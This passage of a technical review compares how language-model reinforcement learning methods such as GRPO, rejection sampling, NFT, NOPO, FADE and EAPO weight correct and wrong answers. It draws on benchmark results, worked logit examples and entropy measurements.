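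The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. On easy test problems, every method Chaudhry compared scored between 92% and 97%. On hard ones, GRPO trained on the curated set scored 52.7%, compared with 29.0% for the untrained model and no more than 29.7% for single-draw rejection sampling. GRPO's advantage was therefore largest where the baseline had the fewest examples. The untrained model solved 98% of a sample of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts, so most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably.

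Resampling over three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That figure may understate the value of fresh responses, because GRPO refreshed its responses about a hundred times as often. It may also overstate their value, because the three-round version trained on more examples for more steps. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could also change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

The other 7.7 points do not isolate the effect of penalties, because GRPO also differed from the three-round version in how often it resampled, how it balanced the problems, its learning rate and its number of responses. Chaudhry lists most of these differences and notes that the result does not contradict Xiong and colleagues. Separating the effect of the failures would require a rejection-sampling run that resamples at every step, or a GRPO run with the negative weights set to zero.

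Chaudhry's curated set excluded all-wrong problems by selecting in advance those with both correct and wrong answers, but this helped neither method. Rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the full mixed set, and GRPO scored 1.0 point lower. GRPO already ignores any group with identical rewards, and the share of such groups on the mixed set grew from under 30% early in training to more than 60% at the end. Removing problems beforehand therefore added little for GRPO.

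### Adding wrong answers to a supervised loss

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT; Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison. It starts from rejection sampling with fresh responses in each round and adds a loss for the wrong ones. Without that loss, the method is rejection sampling on the same problems with the same sampling schedule.

The construction treats the old policy as a mixture of two policies, one that produces its correct answers and one that produces its wrong answers. If r is the share of correct answers to a problem, then

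π_old = r · π⁺ + (1 − r) · π⁻

The aim is to train the new policy, π_θ, to match π⁺. Since π_old and r are known, any choice of π_θ implies a matching policy for the wrong answers:

implied π⁻ = (π_old − r · π_θ) / (1 − r)

NFT trains this implied policy to make the observed wrong answers likely. It needs no second network, because the formula uses only the new policy and the old policy's stored probabilities.

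Suppose a model gives the right answer 25% of the time, a common wrong answer 60% of the time and a rarer wrong answer 15% of the time. The two wrong answers make up 80% and 20% of its mistakes. At the start of training π_θ equals π_old, so the implied policy for wrong answers gives the common one a probability of (0.60 − 0.25 · 0.60) / 0.75, or 60%. That probability reaches the observed 80% only if π_θ stops giving the common wrong answer. Fitting the implied policy to the mistakes therefore trains π_θ to stop making them.

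Let R be an answer's importance ratio, π_θ / π_old. The two losses are

correct answer: −log R

wrong answer: −log [(1 − r · R) / (1 − r)]

While the policy being trained is still the same as the one that generated the answers, a correct answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of −r / (1 − r), where r is the share of correct answers. Each wrong answer gets −1/3 if two out of eight are correct, and −3 if six are. NFT, a supervised method, can also multiply both weights by a factor set for each problem. A factor of 1 − r gives the reward minus the group's average, and √((1 − r) / r) gives exactly GRPO's weights, so the two methods' on-policy updates are then the same.

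Chen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fitting the wrong answers leads to the same policy as fitting the correct ones. The wrong answers would then be redundant, so any benefit from them in practice comes from having limited data and from how training proceeds.

The experiments used about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each round used 512 problems, with 16 answers to each. Training excluded problems whose answers were all correct or all wrong. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, replaces such problems with ones that have both correct and wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

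| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | Not reported |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

NFT beat positive-only training by 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger. Positive-only training still achieved about four-fifths of NFT's improvement on both models. Entropy fell under rejection sampling and rose under NFT and DAPO, consistent with the RAFT++ result.

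The two methods differ in more than their use of wrong answers. NFT weighted each problem by 1 − r, while the rejection-sampling baseline weighted all problems equally. In NFT, a correct answer had a weight of 0.94 if the problem was solved once in 16 attempts, and 0.06 if it was solved 15 times. Chen and colleagues found that giving harder problems more weight improved accuracy, so this choice probably explains some of the gap. Their baseline also lacked the importance ratios and clipping that had brought RAFT++ close to GRPO. The 3.4 and 6.4 points are best read as rough upper estimates of how much the wrong answers added here.

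NFT also limits the penalty for wrong answers by setting a minimum value for the expression inside the logarithm. Without this limit, the wrong-answer loss would grow without bound as r · R approaches 1, which can happen when a wrong answer becomes more likely during training. Lowering the minimum to allow harsher penalties reduced accuracy.

Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more for larger models, but their 7-billion-parameter model had specialised mathematics training and their 32-billion-parameter model did not. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) compared three sizes from one model family on a different task, in which each model had to pick the one program out of two to five that passed all its tests. GRPO and RAFT both trained on fresh responses for the same number of updates.

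GRPO's lead over RAFT was about 12.6 points at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. When the models had to rank all the programs, however, the lead grew with model size, and RAFT's training reward levelled off or fell in the two larger models. At the largest size, RAFT still almost matched GRPO on programs that were nearly correct, with 65.2% compared with 66.8%, and used about a third as much compute per training step.

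Discarding failures may have hurt performance so much more here than in mathematics because of the task's format. A random guess picks the right program 32% of the time, so many of the responses that RAFT trains the model on reach the right choice through poor reasoning. GRPO reinforces those lucky responses too, but it also penalises similar reasoning when the guess is wrong. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer is much harder to solve by luck, so a correct answer is better evidence of sound reasoning.

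## Training on wrong answers alone

Negative-aware fine-tuning trains on both correct and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues tried leaving out the correct answers and only penalising the wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the resulting model scored nearly as well on a single attempt as models trained with PPO and GRPO.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. In each round, the model generated eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, and a verifier scored each response +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was not. Reward-only training updated the model on only the correct responses, and penalty-only training on only the incorrect ones. PPO and GRPO used both.

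### Accuracy over one attempt and over 256

The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Zhu and colleagues sampled n responses to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and estimated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 256, a problem with a single correct response adds almost nothing to pass@1 but counts as solved at pass@256. A large k therefore measures how many problems the model can solve at all, and a small k measures how reliably it solves them. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent.

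| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Reward-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalty-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

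On a single attempt at MATH, penalty-only training gained 12.5 points and GRPO gained 13.1. Reward-only training had the best single-attempt scores on the two smaller benchmarks, but it helped less as the number of attempts (k) grew. Zhu and colleagues report that it fell below the untrained model beyond k = 8. On MATH this happened earlier, at k = 4, and on AIME 2025 the reward-only and untrained models scored almost the same at k = 64 and k = 128.

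There is less evidence that penalties made new problems solvable. At k = 256, the penalty-only model matched the untrained one on MATH and AMC23, and its lead on AIME 2025 was two problems out of 30. The model became more reliable without losing the range of problems it could solve before training.

Qwen3-4B can answer directly or in a "thinking" mode, where it first writes out long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with thinking off, using 64 responses per problem. On MATH, penalty-only training reached 94.0 at pass@1 and 98.0 at pass@64, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 for GRPO. The original model scored 94.5 and 97.8 with thinking on, so both methods probably brought out an ability the model already had. Reward-only training did not bring out this ability and made the MATH and AMC23 results worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it reinforced the model's dominant way of answering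 and suppressed better ones.

### How penalties can favour correct answers

Zhu and colleagues explain the result through the logit changes described earlier, in which a penalty favours alternatives that the model already gives a relatively high probability. In their formula, the downward push on the penalised token's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Wrong answers still contain much correct grammar and algebra. The model gives these tokens probabilities near 1, so the penalty changes them little.

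The loss they trained with behaves slightly differently. It divides the token's probability by its probability under the model that generated the response. This cancels the factor of p on the first step, so a rare wrong token still gets a push close to full strength whenever the model samples it. The push gets weaker only on average, because the model samples a rarer token less often.

The formula also can't explain why reward-only and penalty-only training produced such different models. Subtracting a baseline of 1 turns the reward-only weights of 1 and 0 into the penalty-only weights of 0 and −1. As shown earlier, a baseline does not change the average on-policy update. The difference must come from estimating that average with a few samples, or from details such as clipping, reusing each batch for several updates and dividing by response length.

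The earlier four-token example shows how sampling could matter. A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, but this time A and B are both correct. The table gives the change in each logit for a step size of 1.

| Method and sampled token | How often | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only, A | 50% | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
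| Reward-only, B | 30% | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Penalty-only, C | 15% | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.85 | +0.05 |
| Penalty-only, D | 5% | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.95 |
| Average over all samples, either method | | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

The averages are identical, but each reward raises one correct token and lowers the other, while each penalty raises both. Reward-only training can therefore narrow the policy by chance, as described earlier for RAFT++. Penalty-only training makes no updates on problems the model always solves. This fits the measured entropy, which fell quickly under reward-only training, stayed close to the untrained model's under penalty-only training, and was in between for PPO and GRPO.

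Penalties need a starting model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Suppose the correct token has a probability of only 1%. A reward raises its logit by 0.99 when the model samples it. Each penalty on a wrong token raises it by 0.01, while moving the logits of likelier wrong tokens by much more. The average effect is again the same, but under penalty-only training no single update clearly favours the right answer. Zhu and colleagues used two models that comfortably met the starting requirement, and they list their focus on Qwen models as a limitation. They also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of penalty-only updates, but not when they kept a small reward for correct responses.

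### The same split on three kinds of model

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of starting models. They used the DAPO-Math problems, again with eight responses per problem, and compared training on correct responses alone and on wrong responses alone with DAPO, which uses both.

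| Starting model | Reward-only | Penalty-only | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in mathematics | Improves | Improves | Improves most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, general pretraining only | Reward drops sharply, then recovers as the model guesses answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuates and the text becomes garbled | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |

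Zhu and colleagues' finding held only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they had used, and in a weaker form. Penalty-only training matched DAPO at pass@32 but did not beat it.

The garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base is an expected result of training on penalties alone. Each penalty moves probability away from something the model tends to write, and no positive update moves it back towards coherent text. After enough penalties have made the plausible alternatives unlikely too, some of the probability goes to tokens that make no sense in context.

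The distilled model's result is harder to explain, because the model starts out good at mathematics. With GRPO it reached 59.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A model therefore seems to need to give good answers a reasonable probability, but that isn't enough. The training schedule may partly explain the result. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, long enough for the decline that Zhu and colleagues had seen. They also split each batch into 16 updates instead of four, so more of the penalties applied to responses from a slightly outdated version of the model.

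The software also causes drift. Even with identical parameters, the program that generates responses and the one that computes gradients assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong responses widened this gap, and that heavier penalties widened it further. Responses that should be on-policy then become slightly off-policy, which can make training collapse.

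Whether penalties preserve variety also depends on which tokens are penalised most. Tang and colleagues multiplied the weights on the most or least probable 20% of tokens in wrong responses by 5 or by 0.2. Entropy rose with heavier penalties on probable tokens and fell with heavier penalties on improbable ones. Similarly, in the four-token example, penalising A, the most likely token, spreads the probabilities more evenly, to about 0.32, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06. Penalising D concentrates probability on A, consistent with the squeezing effect.

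Tang and colleagues also counted how many short word sequences in the model's responses had never appeared earlier in training. Penalty-only training produced the most and reward-only training the fewest. They interpret the new sequences as discovery of new reasoning, but garbled text would also contain many of them. Their best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from training on both correct and wrong responses, with correct ones given half the weight of wrong ones.

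### What penalties do inside PPO and GRPO

If penalties steer a model towards good alternatives when used alone, they might do the same inside PPO and GRPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tests this by looking back from the end of training. It takes the final model's responses to a set of held-out prompts and treats them as the place where training was heading. At each earlier checkpoint it computes

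score = ∇L_end · ∇L

where L_end is the loss on those final responses and L is the training loss. A positive score means that the next update would make the final responses more likely. Gradients add up, so the rewards and the penalties each get a separate score at the same checkpoint.

The paper first applies this test to Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a penalty-only method for making a model forget specific training examples. In two small Llama models, the scores stayed positive over all 70 updates, so the penalties steered the model in a consistent direction. This result is partly built into the test, because only the penalties moved the model towards its final state. The alignment also weakened over time, in line with the decline after long penalty-only training.

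In PPO and GRPO, the rewards consistently pushed the model towards its final responses, while the penalties pushed it away from them and, in most settings, nearly cancelled the effect of the rewards. For GRPO, this held in function calling, simulated retail conversations and MATH problems, each tested with a different model. The paper concludes that penalties in these methods do not steer the model towards a lasting target, but probably keep it exploring.

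The opposite signs may have a simpler cause. On-policy responses, right or wrong, share much of their wording with what the final model writes, so rewarding almost any of them would raise the probability of the final model's responses, and penalising almost any of them would lower it. The scores could therefore have opposite signs even if the penalties were removing exactly the right mistakes. The test is better evidence against a simple extension of Zhu and colleagues' account than for exploration, which it does not measure directly.

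Fresh sampling alone doesn't produce the pattern. When the researchers ran DPO on new pairs from the current policy, the penalties opposed the final responses early in training and supported them later. In distillation, where a teacher model scores each token that the student writes, the penalties supported the final responses throughout. A teacher's scores for individual tokens may give penalties a more consistent direction than a single judgement of the whole response.

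### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) uses Zhu and colleagues' result to support the much broader claim that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. Cheng presents no experiments, and argues instead that prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences.

Which of two responses is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they need, and these considerations affect one another. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so a model trained on comparisons learns surface features that go along with approval, such as agreeing with the user. By contrast, a response either breaks a prohibition such as "do not invent citations" or does not, and people can check each prohibition separately. Each new prohibition rules out more responses and never readmits one. Cheng claims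 that with enough prohibitions, nearly every remaining response is acceptable. Cheng borrows from Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirming cases proves it.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments give little support to the idea that wrong answers are easier to specify than correct ones. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and unlimited wrong ones, so the correct answer is easier to specify. Their verifier also gave both methods the same information, because it marked each response as either correct or wrong. The labels for penalty-only training were therefore no easier to produce, and it did better at large k because of how it used them.

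The claim that prohibitions steadily narrow the options applies to fixed rules, not to training penalties. Lowering one response's probability raises the probability of others, which may include responses that earlier penalties had suppressed. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text that no one had thought to prohibit. A model can also satisfy a long list of prohibitions by giving useless answers. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training, and would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

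Cheng also predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser responses because they have learned more about what to leave out. Tang and colleagues found that penalty-only training made responses longer and reward-only training made them shorter. This is indirect evidence against Cheng's prediction, which concerns capable models in general.

The argument is stronger where a check can reject an answer but can't confirm one. A program that fails a test is definitely wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still contain errors. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often this happened with Qwen3-4B before training. Among programs that passed the public tests, 20.7% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 64.5% on the TACO benchmark. Rewarding every program that passes would reinforce those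 errors.

Their method, NOPO, penalises only the failures. It multiplies each penalty by the share of the 16 responses to that problem that passed, so a problem with no passing responses has no effect. Subtracting the group's average reward would give a failure the same weight. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by a factor that shrinks as the failure becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. NOPO is therefore close to the negative half of GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation. The table compares the two methods on Qwen3-4B, evaluated with complete checks.

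| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@16 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

With hundreds of attempts per problem, the penalty-only model trained with NOPO solved many more problems than the untrained model, a clear gain that Zhu and colleagues did not find at large k. With a single attempt, it barely improved on CodeContests and did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. GRPO raised pass@1 on CodeContests by 12 points, even though about a fifth of the programs it rewarded at the start of training were wrong. A high pass@512 is also hard to use here, because someone still has to find the correct program among the 512, and passing the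 public tests doesn't prove that a program is correct.

Xu and colleagues also found that penalising failures without the group weight did worse than NOPO, with or without the fading factor. NOPO never trains on the passing responses, but they still matter because their number determines how much weight the penalties get.

The benefit also depends on how many mistakes the checks catch. Public tests caught between 82% and 91% of wrong programs. On OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, the model looked for errors in its own answers and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. NOPO's pass@16 there was within a point of GRPO's, slightly higher with Qwen3-4B and slightly lower with Qwen3-8B.

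## Choosing how heavily failures count

A developer who penalises failures must also decide how much they count relative to successes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods by the total weight each puts on successes and on failures. Experiments at Meta on programming problems suggest that the best balance changes during training.

### Total weight at different solve rates

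Let p be the solve rate, the share of responses to a problem that the verifier marks as correct. If a method gives each success a weight of w_S and each failure a weight of −w_F, the total weights per sampled response are

successes: m_S = p · w_S

failures: m_F = (1 − p) · w_F

In GRPO without standard-deviation scaling, if successes get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, the baseline is p, the fraction of responses that succeed. Each success then has weight w_S = 1 − p, and each failure has weight w_F = p. Multiplying each weight by the fraction of responses it applies to gives the same total, p(1 − p), for successes and failures.

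| Solve rate | Weight on each success | Weight on each failure | Total on successes | Total on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

On a hard problem that the model solves once in ten attempts, the one success counts as much as the nine failures combined. The reverse holds on an easy problem that it solves nine times in ten. Problems that the model solves half the time get the most weight. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps successes and failures equal but reduces the differences between problems, with totals of 0.3 for the hard and easy problems and 0.5 for those solved half the time.

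Decugis and colleagues vary the balance with a method they call AsymGRPO, which divides the weight on failures by a constant δ:

m_S = p(1 − p), m_F = p(1 − p) / δ

A δ of 1 gives GRPO, a δ of 0.5 doubles the weight on failures, and a δ of 2 halves it.

With on-policy responses, δ changes less than these totals suggest. As shown earlier, adding the same constant to every weight leaves the average update unchanged. Adding w_F gives each success a weight of w_S + w_F and each failure a weight of zero. For any one problem, δ therefore affects only the size of the average update, through w_S + w_F, and not its direction. Under AsymGRPO this sum is (1 − p) + p/δ, which is 1 for every problem when δ is 1, and 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 at the three solve rates in the table when δ is 0.5. On average, doubling the weight on failures by setting δ to 0.5 acts like a larger step size, especially on easy problems.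 As with penalty-only training, any other effect must come from sampling noise or from training details such as clipping.

### Lost entropy and one-directional updates

Decugis and colleagues trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had first fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. It initially solved about 30% of the training problems. The other was Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, which solved about 50% of a harder selection of problems.

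On the 7B model, entropy fell quickly when successes were weighted more heavily and stayed high when failures were. Decugis and colleagues attribute the fall to correct solutions being similar, so that rewarding them heavily concentrates the policy on a few ways of answering. Their formula for the change in entropy does not support this explanation, because its imbalance term has the opposite sign and would raise entropy when successes outweigh failures. The evidence for the effect is therefore the measured entropy. They also found that entropy did not predict pass@100 or learning speed, so keeping it high is not enough to keep a model's solutions varied.

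With more weight on failures, reward and pass@1 rose quickly at first, but reward later declined and GRPO caught up. To find out why, Decugis and colleagues subtracted the starting parameters from the trained ones and measured how much of the change lay along a single direction. They looked mainly at the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's hidden embedding into logits.

Their explanation is that failures differ from one another more than successes do. Suppose two successes have hidden embeddings of (1, 1) and (1, 1), and two failures have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The successes add up to (2, 2), but the failures add up to (2, 0) because their second components cancel. Summing over thousands of varied failures leaves mostly the direction they share. In the trained models, that direction lowered the logits of nearly the whole vocabulary, including Chinese, Russian and Arabic tokens irrelevant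 to programming. Learning to avoid such tokens could produce quick gains without teaching the model much about solving problems.

| Model | Training | Output-layer change along one direction | Share of the whole model's change in the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 62% | Under 10% |
| 7B | AsymGRPO, δ of 0.3 or 0.5 | 78–96% | 88–97% |
| 32B | GRPO | 2% | 0.7% |
| 32B | AsymGRPO, δ of 0.8 | 46% | 4% |

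The effect looks weaker at 32B, but δ was also closer to 1 there, so model size may not be the reason. Decugis and colleagues also tested periodically moving the last four layers back towards their starting values. This erased most of AsymGRPO's gains but helped GRPO, which had spread its learning more widely through the model.

The accuracy results are less clear. The table gives percentages for the 7B model on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, and on AIME, whose mathematics problems the training data did not cover. Each pair of numbers gives pass@1, then pass@100.

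| Training | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 / 52.2 | 32.6 / 78.1 | 21.3 / 70.8 |
| GRPO | 37.4 / 62.5 | 37.9 / 81.4 | 24.6 / 68.3 |
| AsymGRPO, δ of 0.5 | 35.7 / 60.5 | 43.1 / 79.2 | 26.6 / 66.0 |

Doubling the weight on failures lowered pass@100 by about two points on all three benchmarks. On AIME, a two-point difference in pass@100 is less than one problem. Decugis and colleagues say that one-directional updates also weaken transfer to AIME, but pass@1 on AIME rose by 5.2 and 2.0 points. On an older and larger version of LiveCodeBench, AsymGRPO was 0.8 points ahead of GRPO at pass@1 and 1.0 behind at pass@100. Decugis and colleagues report no accuracy results for a fixed δ at 32B.

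### FADE

FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) adjusts the weights during training. Besides δ, it has a second setting, α, and it multiplies the weights on both successes and failures by (1 − p)^(α − 1). With δ at 1, each side's total becomes p(1 − p)^α. When α rises from 1 to 2, this total peaks at a solve rate p of one third instead of one half, so harder problems count more.

The model may learn more from hard problems, but their updates are noisier because successes are rare. Decugis and colleagues estimate that, for a model solving half its problems on average, an α of 3 is worthwhile only if problems with a solve rate of 0.25 provide at least 2.25 times as much useful signal as average ones. As the model improves, fewer hard problems remain, and a high α wastes more of the data.

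FADE therefore sets α from a moving average of the solve rate, p̂, and δ from a moving average of entropy, Ĥ:

α = 3(1 − p̂) / (2p̂), kept between 1 and 3

δ = 1 + Ĥ − H*, kept between 0.3 and 1

H* is a target entropy, which worked best at half the initial value. While entropy is above the target, successes and failures count equally. Once it falls below, failures count up to 3.3 times as much.

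The next table shows two points in a hypothetical run. Early on, the average solve rate is 0.3 and entropy is above the target, so α is 3 and δ is 1. Later, the solve rate is 0.6 and entropy is 0.5 below the target, so α is 1 and δ is 0.5.

| Solve rate of the problem | Early total on each side | Later total on successes | Later total on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
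| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Early training almost ignores problems the model has nearly mastered. Later training returns to them and concentrates on the remaining failures.

Decugis and colleagues compared FADE with GRPO and with two fixed schemes. The first sets α to 2 and gives successes and failures equal total weight. The second gives successes a total weight of p(1 − p)² and failures a total weight of p²(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, so successes count nine times as much as failures when p is 0.1 and one-ninth as much when p is 0.9. Each pair of numbers is again pass@1 and pass@100.

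| Model and training | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 37.4 / 62.5 | 37.9 / 81.4 | 24.6 / 68.3 |
| 7B, α of 2 | 40.3 / 66.0 | 41.8 / 77.9 | 26.6 / 64.9 |
| 7B, balance set by solve rate | 40.0 / 64.9 | 41.1 / 86.1 | 27.4 / 66.6 |
| 7B, FADE | 40.7 / 68.2 | 44.5 / 83.7 | 28.6 / 68.3 |
| 32B, GRPO | 62.0 / 83.7 | 58.4 / 94.9 | 46.1 / 80.0 |
| 32B, α of 2 | 61.2 / 82.9 | 41.2 / 91.7 | 27.4 / 84.6 |
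| 32B, balance set by solve rate | 62.8 / 83.3 | 70.3 / 93.3 | 58.7 / 83.3 |
| 32B, FADE | 63.1 / 85.3 | 64.6 / 93.3 | 52.7 / 83.1 |

FADE had the best LiveCodeBench scores on both models. At 7B, it beat GRPO by 3.3 points at pass@1, but a fixed α of 2, which doesn't favour failures, beat GRPO by 2.9. FADE's larger advantage over the fixed α was speed, as it reached its best pass@1 about 20,000 steps earlier at 7B and 2,000 steps earlier at 32B. Removing the adjustment of δ made entropy collapse, and removing the adjustment of α lowered pass@100.

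At 32B, the fixed scheme that sets the balance by solve rate beat FADE by about six points at pass@1 on both years of AIME, so choosing a balance for each problem may transfer better than applying one δ to all of them. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) takes a similar approach with a method also called AsymGRPO, which has separate settings for the solve rates at which successes and failures count most.

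FADE's results also cast doubt on whether one-directional updates are harmful in themselves. In the 7B run shown in the table, which had an entropy target of 1.0, the share of the output-layer change along one direction rose from 56% at step 10,000 to 88% at step 40,000. With a target of 1.3, the share reached 91%, yet that model scored higher on AIME 2025 than the one in the table, with 31.3 at pass@1 and 70.7 at pass@100. The concentration may do less damage late in training, after the model has learned from a more even balance.

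### Reducing the weight on successes

Zhu and colleagues changed the balance by lowering the weight on correct answers. Their method, Weighted-REINFORCE, gives each wrong answer a weight of −1 and each correct answer a weight of λ, which they set to 0.1. At a solve rate of p, the total weight is 0.1p for successes and, in magnitude, 1 − p for failures. Failures therefore outweigh successes by 90 to 1 when p is 0.1, 10 to 1 when p is 0.5, and 1.1 to 1 when p is 0.9.

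On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 76.6% at pass@1 on MATH, 10.6% on AIME 2025 and 62.0% on AMC23. Each score was 0.3 points above GRPO's and at most about a point above penalty-only training's. At pass@256, it scored 96.7%, 56.7% and 97.5% on the same benchmarks, solving one more AIME problem and one fewer AMC23 problem than penalty-only training.

The small reward adds little to accuracy in these results. Its main benefit is preventing the late decline of penalty-only training. The average on-policy update for each problem is only 10% larger than with penalties alone, but some individual updates directly raise the probability of a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues give results for only one value of λ, so it is unclear whether 0.1 is the best choice.

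The results in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), like Tang and colleagues' best validation results, favour giving successes less weight than failures. Reducing the weight on correct responses in GRPO consistently improved pass@k, while increasing it brought no improvement and made entropy collapse. But reducing the weight could also make training collapse late on, when wrong answers that the model was confident in displaced correct ones.

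### Answers that are better or worse, not right or wrong

In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the balance on medical questions with no single correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese datasets, RJUA (urology) and CMD (medical dialogues). The reward combined correct formatting, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning, and a judge model's rating of the reasoning. The model wrote four responses to each question, and those with rewards below the group's average became negative examples.

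Training on only the above-average responses (reward-only) or only the below-average ones (penalty-only) improved some measures and worsened others. On CMD, the judge model scored the answers 0.783 after reward-only training, 0.649 after GRPO and 0.544 after penalty-only training, but the order was reversed for word overlap and similarity in meaning. Averaged over these three measures, penalty-only training scored lower than GRPO on both CMD and RJUA. Reward-only training scored lower than GRPO on RJUA and tied with it on CMD.

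Zeng and colleagues varied the weight on either above-average or below-average responses from 0.05 to 5 while holding the other weight at 1. A weight of 5 on below-average responses gave the highest training reward, but the model fluctuated heavily late in training. A weight of 5 on above-average responses made entropy collapse almost completely.

Their own method, EAPO, keeps the weight on below-average responses at 1 and changes the weight on the others as entropy changes:

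weight on above-average responses = 0.2 × current entropy / initial entropy

If entropy halves, this weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and if entropy doubles, it rises to 0.4, but it cannot exceed 2. The table gives an average of word overlap and similarity in meaning, for single responses and for the best of eight. It omits the judge's score, on which penalty-only training had done worst.

| Weights, above-average : below-average | RJUA, Qwen3-8B | CMD, Qwen3-8B | RJUA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
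|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 0.635 | 0.457 | 0.624 |
| 0 : 1 | 0.662 | 0.521 | 0.614 |
| GRPO, 1 : 1 | 0.655 | 0.503 | 0.657 |
| 0.1 : 1 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.668 |
| 0.2 : 1 | 0.672 | 0.508 | Not reported |
| 1 : 5 | 0.669 | 0.513 | Not reported |
| EAPO | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.675 |

The best fixed ratio on RJUA was one to five, whichever side of the ratio Zeng and colleagues changed, but this did not hold on CMD. EAPO led only on Qwen2.5. Many of the gaps are also small compared with the noise between runs. A second run with equal weights on RJUA scored 0.648 instead of 0.655.

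EAPO's clearer benefit is that it needs less tuning. On RJUA, varying the fixed weight on above-average responses between 0.05 and 0.2 changed the word-overlap score by 0.074, but varying EAPO's starting weight over the same range changed it by only 0.011.

### Why the recommended balances differ

Decugis et al., Zhu et al. and Zeng et al. all found that too much weight on successes reduces entropy. They also recommend keeping some weight on successes, because training that relied too heavily on failures became unstable or declined. FADE and EAPO both give failures relatively more weight when entropy falls.

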